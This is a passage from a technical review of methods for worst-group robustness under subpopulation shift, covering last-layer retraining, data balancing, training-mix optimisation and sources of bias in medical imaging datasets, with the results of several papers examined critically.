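Reweighting can't help with an unseen background, because there are no examples to reweight. The features may still contain the necessary information, though. *Last Layer Re-Training* reports an experiment on ImageNet-9, which comes from the same collection that Yang and colleagues used to build ImageNetBG. An ImageNet network whose classifier was refitted on ordinary pictures classified 92% of objects correctly against black backgrounds and 86% against randomly swapped ones. Adding pictures with swapped backgrounds to the refitting data improved both results, as well as accuracy on objects pasted onto paintings, which the refitting data did not include.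 The classifier needed varied backgrounds to learn to ignore them, and balancing the existing data cannot add new backgrounds.

The calculation supports the pattern in the table better than the experiment does. In their default setting, Yang and colleagues had no annotations and balanced by class, which hardly changes a dataset whose classes are already about equal. Classes are about equal in MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, the two datasets with attribute imbalance alone, so the zero was to be expected. They are also about equal in ImageNetBG and Living17, two of the three datasets with unseen values, and the two losses of 0.4 points for that shift are probably random variation.

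Yang and colleagues conclude that ERM features are good enough only for certain shifts, and they describe the gain from relearning features under attribute imbalance as notable. But that gain is 1.1 points, which is smaller than the 2.3-point standard deviation of ERM's score on MultiNLI over three runs.

Class balancing probably also accounts for much of the 8.1-point gain under spurious correlation, since CRT helped much more on CelebA, where blond people are rare, than on MetaShift, where the classes are about equal in size.

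### How much the refitting data contribute

Refitting uses data that are new to the network, and it may also balance the classes and the groups. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) separated these effects by refitting the same kind of network in three ways on half the validation set. The first row below gives a baseline without refitting, trained by class-balanced ERM on the training and held-out data combined.

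| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM, no refitting | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Refit, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Refit, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Refit, groups balanced (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Waterbirds is an exception because its validation set splits each class evenly across backgrounds, with 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each. Refitting on this set removes the correlation between bird type and background even without balancing, which is why the second row shows 88.0% for Waterbirds, while the same procedure gives 41.9% on CelebA. Group annotations add nothing on Waterbirds once the classes are balanced.

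This confound affects every method that is trained on the Waterbirds validation set and described as needing no group annotations. Sagawa and colleagues used group annotations to build that set, so any method that refits on it benefits from them indirectly.

The other three datasets show how much balancing contributes. On CelebA, class balancing adds 31.8 points and group balancing another 13.3. On CivilComments, nearly all the gain comes from balancing the classes. Averaged over the four datasets, class-balanced refitting reaches 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% for unbalanced refitting. LaBonte and colleagues also found that balancing the classes while learning the features made little difference after refitting, consistent with the benchmark's losses of 0.2 and 0.3 points.

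MultiNLI helps explain the zero under attribute imbalance. With ERM features, class-balanced refitting gains only 0.1 points there over unbalanced refitting, while group-balanced refitting gains 6.2. The features therefore held useful information that class-balanced refitting did not use. That information may not have concerned a rare attribute, though. Of the training pairs with a negation word, 76% are contradictions, so group-balanced refitting may have removed a spurious correlation, which the benchmark does not mark for this dataset. Group-balanced refitting also gains only 1.6 points over the first row of the table, because ERM on MultiNLI benefits from training on the held-out examples.

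The groups often don't need to be fully balanced. On CelebA, LaBonte and colleagues started with 92 people from each group and replaced some of the blond men with blond women, which left the total and the class balance unchanged. With only 25% of the worst-group examples left (23 blond men on CelebA), refitting the classifier still gave about two-thirds of the full improvement over ERM, averaged over the four datasets. Part of that improvement comes from balancing the classes.

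#### The effect of holding data out

Refitting the last layer on held-out data can help even when those data are as unbalanced as the training data. LaBonte and colleagues trained a network on 95% of a dataset and refitted its last layer on the other 5%, with balanced classes in both stages. Compared with class-balanced ERM on all the data, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points, with gains on every dataset except MultiNLI. In one version they split only the training set, so they did not use the balanced Waterbirds validation set. A random 5% of the Waterbirds training set contains about three waterbirds on land.

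They leave the reason open. It may be that the model memorises the training images, which is why Nguyen and colleagues refitted on a separate part of the data. On MultiNLI, holding out even 5% of the training data for the refit seems to hurt performance more than the refit improves it.

The choice of held-out examples also matters. A variant by LaBonte and colleagues selects examples that the trained network and an earlier version of it classify differently, and adjusts the existing last layer instead of fitting a new one. It reached 83.9% on CelebA without training on group annotations, though it used some to choose settings. Random examples did nearly as well on average, at 80.2%, but their results varied much more between runs.

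Another variant adjusted the last layer using examples the network had misclassified. On MultiNLI, the adjusted layer still got almost all of these examples wrong, and sometimes all of them. LaBonte and colleagues take this as evidence that learning them would require different features. Even so, worst-group accuracy on the test set was 72.2%, so a classifier can improve on a group without fitting its hardest examples.

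Selecting examples by loss can also help with an attribute that the annotations miss. Ghaznavi and colleagues tested this on a dataset with two misleading attributes, colour and style, with only style annotated. Their method reduced reliance on both attributes more than methods that used the annotated groups did.

### Larger and newer pretrained models

Better pretraining improves the features, but it doesn't always produce a good last layer. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on CelebA with different architectures and pretraining. The best worst-group accuracy was 51% with plain ERM and 92.2% after refitting the last layer. After refitting, the networks with the highest average accuracy generally also had the highest worst-group accuracy on every image dataset they tested except one of chest X-rays.

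Larger pretraining collections can make training the features on the target data almost irrelevant. With a ConvNext network pretrained on about 22,000 ImageNet classes, refitting the classifier gave 94.0% on Waterbirds before the features were trained on that dataset and 94.3% afterwards. This result is less surprising because those classes include many of the birds in Waterbirds. On CelebA, features from a network that had not been trained for the task reached 88.3%, about four points below the best trained ones. Yang and colleagues also found consistent gains from larger pretraining collections.

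The text experiments in these papers date from 2022 and 2023 and mostly used BERT. LaBonte and colleagues suggested that refitting could also give large language models the benefits of class balancing without training them again, but they did not test this.

#### Tabular foundation models in 2026

Kim and colleagues tested a similar idea in October 2026 on TabPFN-3, whose worst-group accuracy fell to 31% in the simulation described earlier. TabPFN-3 classifies a new row by a weighted vote among the labelled rows that it receives as context. The weight of context row i is

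α_i = exp(k_i · ũ) / Σ_j exp(k_j · ũ), with ũ = u ⊙ s(u)

Here k_i and u are vectors representing the context row and the new row, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A small network with 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model, produces the scaling factors s(u). Training only this network changes which rows count as similar without changing the underlying representations.

Kim and colleagues trained it with GroupDRO. They had no group annotations, so they clustered the model's representations within each class and treated the clusters as groups. In the simulation, the median share of a row's voting weight that went to its own group rose from 23% to 56% after the adaptation for rare groups, and fell from 97% to 64% for common groups.

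They also compared this with training other parts of the model. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over five real datasets, including ones on bank marketing and credit card defaults. Without adaptation, the model averaged 47.9%.

| Part trained | Share of parameters | Average loss (ERM) | Worst-group loss (GroupDRO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added input layer | 0.06–0.16% | 45.5% | 66.6% |
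| Encoder | 99.2% | 48.4% | 68.9% |
| Whole model | about 100% | 48.0% | 69.0% |
| Decoder | 0.8% | 48.7% | 71.9% |
| Query scaling only | 0.016% | 47.3% | 72.6% |

The choice of loss changed the score by more than 20 points, and the choice of which part of the model to train changed it by at most six. Relearning the representations brought no advantage, which supports the DFR claim for a much newer kind of model. Training the whole model could in principle make the same change as training the scaling network, so its lower score is probably due to overfitting or harder optimisation. The same adaptation raised the five-dataset average for four other tabular foundation models by 15.0 to 22.2 points.

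The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from balancing the classes. Every cluster lies within one class, so GroupDRO can give a rare class more weight even if the clusters are meaningless. Class-balanced training of the same 8,320 parameters would separate the effect of balancing the classes from the effect of the clusters, as the middle rows did in the experiments by LaBonte and colleagues.

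The adaptation can also lower worst-group accuracy. On ACS Income, a dataset for predicting income from US census surveys, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.1% on average over three states, but fell from 77.0% to 70.9% in Massachusetts. Before the adaptation, TabPFN-3 already did much better on the worst group in Massachusetts than in Arizona or Michigan. When Kim and colleagues trained on Massachusetts and tested on Michigan, worst-group accuracy fell from 71.9% to 66.4%, although the average over three such transfers between states rose by about four points.

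## Whether balanced groups are the best training mix

Group weights, group subsampling and DFR are all meant to make groups count equally. But balanced data can be expensive to collect, and equal groups may not be the best target. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the proportions of four groups freely and tested every resulting model on balanced data. Its main measure is adjusted accuracy, the plain average of the group accuracies, so a mix can score well even if accuracy is low for one group.

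### A Gaussian model of group accuracy

Their theory gives each example a label y and an attribute a, both equal to +1 or −1. The features have a core part z₁, which depends only on the label, and an attribute part z₂, which depends only on the attribute. Both follow normal distributions:

z₁ ~ N(y·μ₁, Σ₁) and z₂ ~ N(a·μ₂, Σ₂)

The separability m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ measures how easy it is to tell the two values apart. For a single feature with a standard deviation of 1, m = 2 puts the two means 2.8 standard deviations apart. The core part has separability m₁ and the attribute part m₂.

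A linear classifier adds up the evidence from both parts and predicts the sign of the total:

score = μ₁ᵀΣ₁⁻¹z₁ + τ · μ₂ᵀΣ₂⁻¹z₂ + b

Here τ is the classifier's relative reliance on the attribute, and b is a constant that favours one class. Within a group, the score has mean y·m₁ + τ·a·m₂ + b and variance m₁ + τ²m₂. The prediction is right when the score has the same sign as y, so the mean has to be multiplied by y. Since y² = 1, this gives

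accuracy = Φ( (m₁ + τ·y·a·m₂ + y·b) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The numerator of the formula printed in the paper is y·m₁ + τ·a·m₂ + y·b, which is correct only for the positive class. With m₁ = 2 and τ = b = 0, the formula would give the negative class an accuracy of 7.9%. The calculations presumably used the correct signs, because the paper reports 92.1% for balanced data, and its equations for the best classifier have the correct signs.

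The training mix determines τ and b, since the model assumes that training finds the linear classifier with the highest accuracy on that mix. Suppose both classes are equally common and a share s of each class has the matching attribute. Then b is zero, and setting the derivative of training accuracy to zero gives

ln[(1 + τ)/(1 − τ)] + 2m₁m₂τ/(m₁ + τ²m₂) = ln[s/(1 − s)]

With m₁ = m₂ = 2, the values Pan and colleagues use, the results are:

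| Share matching in training | τ | Matching groups | Mismatched groups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 64% | 0.1 | 93.9% | 89.7% | 91.8% |
| 94% | 0.5 | 97.1% | 73.6% | 85.4% |

The last row is close to the correlation in Waterbirds.

### Mixes that match the balanced one

Pan and colleagues computed adjusted accuracy for a grid of 49³, or 117,649, training mixes. The balanced mix scored 0.921. The best tenth of the grid all scored at least 0.918, so thousands of unbalanced mixes were at most 0.3 percentage points below the balanced one.

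No training mix can beat the balanced one in this model, because the test data are balanced and training on the test mix yields the best linear classifier for it. But some unbalanced mixes do exactly as well. If the classes are equally common and the attribute is unrelated to the label, the equations give τ = 0 and b = 0 however rare one attribute value is. A training set with 99% of each kind of bird on water would then be as good as one with half on water and half on land.

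That result depends on having unlimited data. Like the formula by Yang and colleagues, the model leaves out the harm from having few examples of a rare attribute value.

Adjusted accuracy also understates the harm from a small departure from balance. The average is flat around its maximum, so it barely changes, while the worst group's accuracy starts to fall immediately. In the second row of the table, a matching share of 64% lowers the average by 0.3 points but the worst group's accuracy by 2.4 points.

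To test this on real networks, Pan and colleagues trained on 343 mixes of each of four datasets: synthetic versions of Waterbirds and UrbanCars (cars pasted onto backgrounds), and subsets of CelebA and CivilComments. On Waterbirds, the best tenth of the mixes reached an adjusted accuracy of 95.9% to 96.6%, compared with 95.3% for the balanced mix. Some of that lead is probably luck, since they picked the best of 343 single runs. When they repeated the top mixes with three random seeds, the averages ranged from 95.4% to 96.5%. Either way, exact balance had no special advantage in adjusted accuracy on Waterbirds.

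### Choosing which data to add

If many mixes are nearly as good as balance, the nearest of them may be cheaper to reach. Pan and colleagues describe a mix by three numbers: the share of positive examples β, and the shares α₊ and α₋ of positive and negative examples whose attribute matches the label. Their rule for adding data works as follows:

1. Train a network by ERM and measure its accuracy on each of the four groups.
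2. Solve the four accuracy equations for m₁, m₂, τ and b.
3. Compute how adjusted accuracy changes with β, α₊ and α₋.
4. Change the mix a little in the direction of steepest increase, and repeat from step 3.

One of their starting mixes shows where the rule leads. It has 9,000 images, and the second row gives the mix that the rule chose as a target for oversampling:

| | Positive, a = +1 | Positive, a = −1 | Negative, a = +1 | Negative, a = −1 |
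|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,124 | 28 | 6,404 | 1,444 |
| Target | 5,799 | 857 | 6,404 | 811 |

The target has nearly equal classes, and 87% to 89% of each class has the same attribute value. The rule therefore removes the class imbalance and the correlation but leaves the attribute imbalance, which is harmless in the model. Full balance at the same total size would need about 3,468 examples of the rarest group instead of 857.

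Pan and colleagues compared the rule with moving towards equal groups, using three starting mixes and steps of the same length. After 15 steps, the worst-group accuracies were:

| Gradient rule / towards balance | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start 1 | 84.2% / 79.7% | 57.9% / 50.9% | 80.2% / 69.3% | 59.7% / 54.5% |
| Start 2 | 73.2% / 65.8% | 40.8% / 29.9% | 64.0% / 51.8% | 32.3% / 30.1% |
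| Start 3 | 90.5% / 88.4% | 49.3% / 45.9% | 76.9% / 75.5% | 61.6% / 51.4% |

The rule did better in all 12 comparisons, by 6.5 points on average, but these are favourable cases because Pan and colleagues chose starting mixes for which the theory predicted a large difference. With three seeds each, the difference in adjusted accuracy was statistically significant at the 5% level in seven of the 12. The curves also tended to converge after more steps, so the results show faster learning rather than higher final accuracy.

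The rule relies on rough estimates of separability. For UrbanCars, the estimated m₁ of 0.567 implies a best possible accuracy of 77.4%, but the best mixes scored 82.6% to 84.4%. A simpler version of the rule, which uses only the sign of each derivative, gave the same result when Pan and colleagues changed the separabilities by 10%.

The paper's resampling experiments are harder to interpret. On Start 2 of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 36.6% when oversampling to equal groups and 54.1% when oversampling to the rule's target. Less repetition could explain the gain, because raising every group to 6,404 images repeats each of the smallest group's 28 images 229 times, compared with 31 times under the rule. The subsampled training sets also differed in size, with 454 images under the rule and only 112 under balancing. For balanced subsampling, the paper lists a worst-group accuracy of 83.7%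 and an average of 77.7%, which is impossible because the worst group cannot be above the average.

Replacing the balanced refitting set in DFR with the rule's mix left worst-group accuracy about the same, which is useful for anyone with few examples of a rare group to refit on.

#### When groups need different amounts of data

An earlier approach takes the number of examples into account. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the expected loss on group g as

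c_g · n_g^(−p) + d_g · n^(−q) + e_g

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total. The first term is what the group's own examples contribute, the second is what all the examples contribute together, and e_g is a loss that no amount of data removes.

Equal groups are then optimal only in special cases. If p = 1 and two groups count equally in the test, the best sizes are proportional to √c_g, so a group whose c is four times the other's should get two-thirds of the data. If the groups instead have equal constants but one makes up only 10% of the population, giving that group 25% of the training set minimizes average loss. Rolf and colleagues found that weighting a rare group more heavily can help, but less than starting with a good mix of data.

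Fitting this law takes many training runs. Pan and colleagues adapted it to their setting, where each new direction needed five runs. The adapted law reached 79.4% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 84.2% for their own rule. The test used Start 1, which they had chosen to suit their own rule.

### How well simple balancing works

Balancing groups can be a good default even if it isn't optimal. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared balancing with more complicated methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They tried 50 hyperparameter settings per method and dataset, ran each five times, and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on annotated validation data. The second and third columns give worst-group accuracy. The next two show how much its average across the four datasets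 changed when they used only weak regularisation, or chose settings by average accuracy.

| Method | Average of four datasets | MultiNLI | Weak regularisation | Chosen by average accuracy | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 67.6% | −9.4 | −15.6 | 39 |
| JTT | 74.1% | 67.5% | −9.9 | −19.7 | 74 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 64.9% | −8.5 | −24.4 | 19 |
| Class resampling | 76.2% | 68.0% | −6.5 | −13.1 | 39 |
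| Group resampling | 78.4% | 69.6% | −12.0 | −17.2 | 33 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.9% | −1.5 | −10.4 | 5 |
| GroupDRO | 80.5% | 78.0% | −10.3 | −14.9 | 39 |

GroupDRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2% and GroupDRO 81.3%, and subsampling takes about an eighth of the time per epoch. Subsampling is also the only method whose results hardly depend on regularisation, which fits the earlier finding that weighting examples stops mattering once a network fits them all.

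On MultiNLI, cutting the groups to equal size leaves 9,126 of the 206,175 training pairs. Only 7% of the pairs contain a negation word, so this misleading clue is minor, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the benefit of removing it doesn't make up for the lost data. GroupDRO keeps all the pairs and can raise a group's weight only as far as its loss requires.

The choice of settings mattered more than balancing the groups. Group subsampling beat ERM by 5.3 points on average, while choosing ERM's settings by average accuracy rather than for the worst group lowered its score by 15.6 points. ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds with settings chosen for the worst group, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported.

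Subsampling, which cuts all groups to the same size, also has theoretical support. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, it lowers the worst-group error of a maximum-margin linear classifier when the noise has heavy tails. This is likely because the classifier's boundary depends on the most extreme points, and a larger group has more of them.

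### When balancing fails or makes no difference

Equal groups remove the association between label and attribute, but the association may not be the only problem. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, work out when removing it is enough. They weight each example by P(y)·P(a)/P(y, a), which makes the label and attribute independent without making all the groups the same size. Training on the reweighted data gives a model that is optimal, and equally accurate however strong the correlation is in use, if two conditions hold:

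- Among examples with the same label, the core features are independent of the attribute.
- Among examples with the same attribute, the rest of the input is independent of the label and the core features.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The Gaussian model meets both by construction, so balancing is guaranteed to work in that model.

Schrouff and colleagues trained models on balanced data in four situations and tested them on data with no association between label and attribute:

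| Data | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, with red or blue noise as the attribute | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Product reviews, with altered common words as the attribute | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits with noise and a second attribute, which they did not balance | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits with a noise colour that depends on both label and attribute | 67.2% | 0.0% |

The first row meets both conditions, and balancing raised its worst-group accuracy from 38.0%. In the third row, the second attribute (the position of a green cross) still predicts the label. In the fourth row, one of the colours appears only when the label and attribute are both 0, so that colour reveals that the label is 0 even in balanced data.

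Balancing did not produce the best possible model for the reviews. Their label is whether readers found the review helpful, so the text causes the label, whereas a digit's identity causes its image. The quality of the text is unrelated to the altered words in the original data, but selecting examples by label and attribute creates a relation between them. Balancing still made the model less sensitive to the altered words and raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2%.

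Balancing can therefore also interfere with other remedies. A penalty that made predictions independent of the altered words worked well on the original reviews. After balancing, moderate amounts of the same penalty made the model's accuracy depend more on the strength of the correlation.

On CelebA, balanced training data raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, and ImageNet pretraining raised it to 72.6%, still well below the average accuracy of 87.4%. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap comes from another attribute that correlates with hair colour. A group that is harder to classify would produce the same gap. Their test set was also small, with only 400 images.

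In other cases the mix hardly matters. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of a fixed size and raised one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. A subgroup here means everyone with a given attribute value, whatever their label. They fitted a line to accuracy against the subgroup's share. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, so fitted accuracy rose by at most 14 percentage points as the share went from 0% to 100%.

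On chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a model fine-tuned on no older patients did as well on older patients as one fine-tuned only on them. On photographs of skin lesions, a model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not been trained on any from that source. Neither the rarity of a subgroup in the earlier training data, nor low initial accuracy on it, nor class imbalance within it consistently predicted which subgroups would benefit.

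Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit of balancing depends on how far apart the subgroups lie in the pretrained model's features. They prove part of this, showing that if two subgroups have nearly the same feature distribution within each class, refitting the last layer on different mixes cannot change their accuracies much relative to each other. This case corresponds to a small m₂ in the Gaussian model. In that model, attribute imbalance does no harm, but the results on skin images contradict this, probably because the lesions themselves look different across sources, whereas the model assumes that the core features are the same for every attribute value.

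### Whether a correlation is equivalent to an imbalance

Anyone who wants to predict the damage from a given mix would like a common scale for different shifts. Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, proposes one. The strength of a correlation is

α = P(a = 1 | y = 1) − P(a = 1 | y = 0)

with labels and attributes now written as 0 and 1. The claim is that this does the same damage to worst-group accuracy as an imbalance ratio of

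r = (1 + α)/(1 − α)

when the classes are equally common. For α = 0.9 the ratio is 19.

In a dataset of 1,000 images with 500 of each label and 500 of each attribute value, a correlation of 0.9 means that 475 images of each label have the matching attribute and 25 do not, a ratio of 475/25 = 19. Mehta defines r as the ratio of the two groups with a = 1, so α and r describe the same dataset. This calculation does not apply to a dataset with a 19:1 imbalance and no correlation.

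Even as a count, the formula is correct only if P(a = 1 | y = 1) and P(a = 1 | y = 0) add up to one. Mehta's general version multiplies r by P(y = 1)/P(y = 0) to allow for unequal classes. This version gives a ratio of blond to non-blond men of 0.071 in CelebA's training set, but the actual ratio is 1,387 to 66,874, or 0.021.

The Gaussian model shows when the claim about damage could be true. The table gives worst-group accuracy with m₁ = 2:

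| Training mix | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.9, m₂ = 0.5 | 85% |
| Correlation of 0.9, m₂ = 2 | 71% |
| Correlation of 0.9, m₂ = 8 | 64% |
| Class imbalance of 19:1, any m₂ | 65% |
| Attribute imbalance of 19:1, any m₂ | 92% |

If the attribute is very easy to recognise, the classifier in effect faces a separate problem for each of the attribute's two values, each with a class imbalance of 19:1, and the correlation does as much damage as that imbalance would. A correlation of the same strength does much less harm when the attribute is hard to recognise, so any conversion rule has to include the attribute's separability.

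Mehta's broader theorem compares problems by the mutual information between a model's predictions and the attribute, given the true label. It is zero for a perfect classifier, but also for one that always predicts the same class and so gets every example of the other class wrong. Two trained models with the same value may therefore differ in worst-group accuracy.

The experiments add little support. Mehta reports that worst-group accuracy differs by 3.7 points between CelebA and Adult Income, a census dataset, close to the predicted 4.1. But in the same paper's baseline results, ERM scores 47.2% on CelebA and 71.2% on Adult Income, a difference of 24 points. The reported difference between CelebA and CivilComments is 5.1 points, but in the baseline results it is 10 to 12 points for all four methods.

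The most direct test pairs coloured digits at a correlation of 0.95 with an imbalance of 10:1, although the formula gives 39:1 for that correlation. Another experiment applies networks trained on Waterbirds to coloured digits without further training and reports over 70% worst-group accuracy. It is hard to see how a network trained to recognise birds could reach that accuracy on digits. Mehta promises the code on publication but did not release it with the paper. A convincing test would train on two sets of the same images, one with the correlation and one with the supposedly equivalent imbalance. It would then repeat the comparison with attributes that are easier and harder to recognise.

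## Medical images in which disease looks or is diagnosed differently across groups

Balancing a dataset does not correct for images that look different across groups or for less reliable diagnoses in one group. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) classifies differences between groups in medical images by their cause. Groups may differ in how common a disease is (prevalence), how it appears in the image (presentation), or how doctors diagnose and label it (annotation). *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) keeps these three types and adds a measure of how easily a model can tell the groups apart.

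### How each disparity arises

Take a classifier that looks for a lung disease in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the attribute. The disease causes visible signs on the X-ray and also leads to a diagnosis, which becomes the recorded label. Sex causes other visible features, such as breast tissue. If nothing else connects sex to the disease, the signs of sex add nothing to the signs of disease:

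P(recorded label | signs of disease, signs of sex) = P(recorded label | signs of disease)

Jones and colleagues call a dataset unbiased when this equation holds. One more causal link is enough to break it:

- In a prevalence disparity, sex affects who has the disease, and the disease then affects both the X-ray and the diagnosis.
- In a presentation disparity, sex affects how the disease looks on the X-ray. For example, doctors may send women for a scan earlier, when the signs are fainter.
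- In an annotation disparity, sex affects the diagnosis directly, so a man and a woman with the same disease and the same signs of it may get different labels.

In the three-factor scheme, a prevalence disparity is a difference between groups in P(y | a), which is part of P(y, a). A presentation disparity is a difference in P(x | y, a), and an annotation disparity is a difference in P(recorded label | x, y, a). Attribute imbalance is not one of these disparities, because a dataset with few women can still satisfy the equation above.

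A disparity is a difference between groups within one dataset. It causes a shift only if it is present in the training data but not when the model is used, or the reverse.

All three disparities can produce the same numbers. Suppose 20% of men have the disease, and a faint shadow appears on the X-rays of 40% of sick men and 10% of healthy men. Among 1,000 men, 80 sick and 80 healthy men then have the shadow, so half of the men with a shadow are sick. The table starts from 1,000 women with the same figures and adds one disparity at a time.

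| Disparity | What happens to the women's data | Women with a shadow | Labelled sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 160 | 80 (50%) |
| Prevalence | Half of the sick women never reach the hospital | 120 | 40 (33%) |
| Presentation | Earlier scans show the shadow in only 20% of sick women | 120 | 40 (33%) |
| Annotation | Doctors miss a third of the sick women | 160 | 53 (33%) |

A model trained on any of the last three datasets would learn that a woman with a faint shadow has a 33% chance of a positive label, if it can recognise her sex from the X-ray.

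### Why one remedy cannot serve all three

Weights can fully correct the prevalence disparity. If the women missing from the training data will be among the patients once the model is in use, counting each sick woman twice brings the estimate back to 50%.

The same weight also gives 50% under the presentation disparity, but it overestimates the risk for women without a shadow. Their estimated risk rises from 18% to 31%, but it should fall to 14% once the hospital scans women at the same stage as men. In the annotation case, no weight corrects the labels of women whose disease the doctors missed, and more data from the same doctors would contain the same errors.

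If women really have the disease about half as often as men, the 33% is right and needs no correction. In that case, a model that could not use sex would give everyone with a shadow a risk of 43%, which is too low for men and too high for women.

Jones and colleagues illustrate both possibilities for each disparity:

| Disparity | A difference to use | A difference to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Older people are more likely to have Alzheimer's disease | Some racial groups have less access to the dermatology clinics that supply the data |
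| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages |
| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when diagnosing osteoporosis | A language model extracts labels from medical reports less accurately in one language |

They consider ERM appropriate if the difference will still exist where the hospital uses the model, and giving the model the patient's age or sex directly may even help. If the difference won't exist there, a prevalence disparity calls for more data or resampling, while an annotation disparity may require new labels. For a presentation disparity, they know of no general remedy except better data. One cannot tell from the training data alone which case applies, since opposite causal explanations can fit the same dataset equally well.

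### When removing group information can help

Invariance methods, which this literature calls fair representation learning, try to remove the group attribute from a network's features. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that doing so can improve accuracy only when the training data contain a bias that the test data lack.

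They define two conditions. Removal is effective if ERM's features would have contained information about the attribute and the invariant features contain none. It is harmless if the invariant features carry as much information about the label in the test data as the whole image does. With R for the features and I for mutual information, the conditions are:

effective: I_train(a; R_ERM) > I_train(a; R_invariant) = 0

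harmless: I_test(label; R_invariant) = I_test(label; x)

The argument then runs as follows:

1. ERM keeps only the information that helps to predict the label. It therefore encodes sex only if the training data are biased.
2. Invariant features can depend only on the signs of disease. They lose nothing only if the signs of sex are useless in the test data, which means that the test data are unbiased.
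3. One distribution cannot be both biased and unbiased. Removal therefore cannot be both effective and harmless if training and test data come from the same distribution.

#### Weak points in the argument

Step 1 is an idealisation, because real networks keep more information than they need. In the Waterbirds experiments on last-layer retraining, networks learned to recognise the birds even when the background predicted every training label. Jones and colleagues accept that with too little data, ERM might encode useless information about the attribute, and that invariance could then help as a regulariser even without a shift. They doubt that this matters for large networks trained on large datasets.

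Step 2 isn't true in general. Suppose a disease leaves a mark on the left lung in men and on the right lung in women, and healthy patients have a harmless mark on the opposite side. A feature that combines the mark's side with signs of the patient's sex identifies every sick patient. If the disease is equally common in both sexes, this feature carries no information about sex, although the network had to use sex to compute it. Removing information about sex could then be effective and harmless even without any shift. A weaker conclusion still holds, because restricting a model can never raise the best accuracy it could reach on data like its training data.

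When prevalence differs between groups, the conflict is real, and Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, give a bound on its cost. As in the earlier Waterbirds example, a classifier that uses invariant features must label the same share f of each group as sick. Its error rate in a group with prevalence π is then at least |f − π|, so the error rates of the two groups satisfy

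e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

If 20% of men and 11% of women have a disease, a model that must predict it at the same rate in both groups will have error rates for men and women that add up to at least nine percentage points, however clear the X-rays are. ERM doesn't have this limit because it doesn't require equal prediction rates.

### The experiments on five medical datasets

Jones and colleagues tested the argument on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. Each task was to tell diseased from healthy patients, and each attribute divided the patients into two groups. The last column gives the separability of the groups, which Jones and Glocker measure as the AUROC of a network trained to predict the attribute. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

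| Dataset | Images | Separability (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Retina | Sex 0.64, age 0.81 |
| HAM10000 | Skin | Sex 0.72, age 0.80 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin | Skin type 0.89 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | Age 0.92, race 0.94, sex 0.98 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | Age 0.93, race 0.95, sex 0.99 |

Jones and colleagues treated the original data as unbiased. They made three biased versions of each training set by altering the data for half of the diseased patients in one group: women, non-white patients, older patients or those with darker skin. They deleted these patients to create a prevalence disparity, blurred their images to create a presentation disparity, or changed their labels to healthy to create an annotation disparity.

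They trained a ResNet-18 on each version with ERM, with an adversarial method similar to DANN, and with a class-conditional method that aligns the two groups' features only among patients with the same label. They did 660 training runs, covering eleven pairs of dataset and attribute, four versions, three methods and five random seeds.

#### Results with and without a shift

When both training and test data were unbiased, the adversarial method matched ERM or did worse in both groups, for all eleven pairs. It fell furthest behind ERM where separability was low. A possible reason is that faint signs of the group are harder to separate from the signs of disease.

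With biased training data and an unbiased test set, the adversarial method did best under presentation disparities, where it improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group if separability was high. It gave little benefit under the other two disparities. At low separability, it did not help under any of the three disparities, and on average it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups. The class-conditional method showed the same trends.

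Separability matters because a model can treat two groups differently only if it can tell them apart. Averaging over the groups gives

P(label | x) = Σ_a P(label | x, a) · P(a | x)

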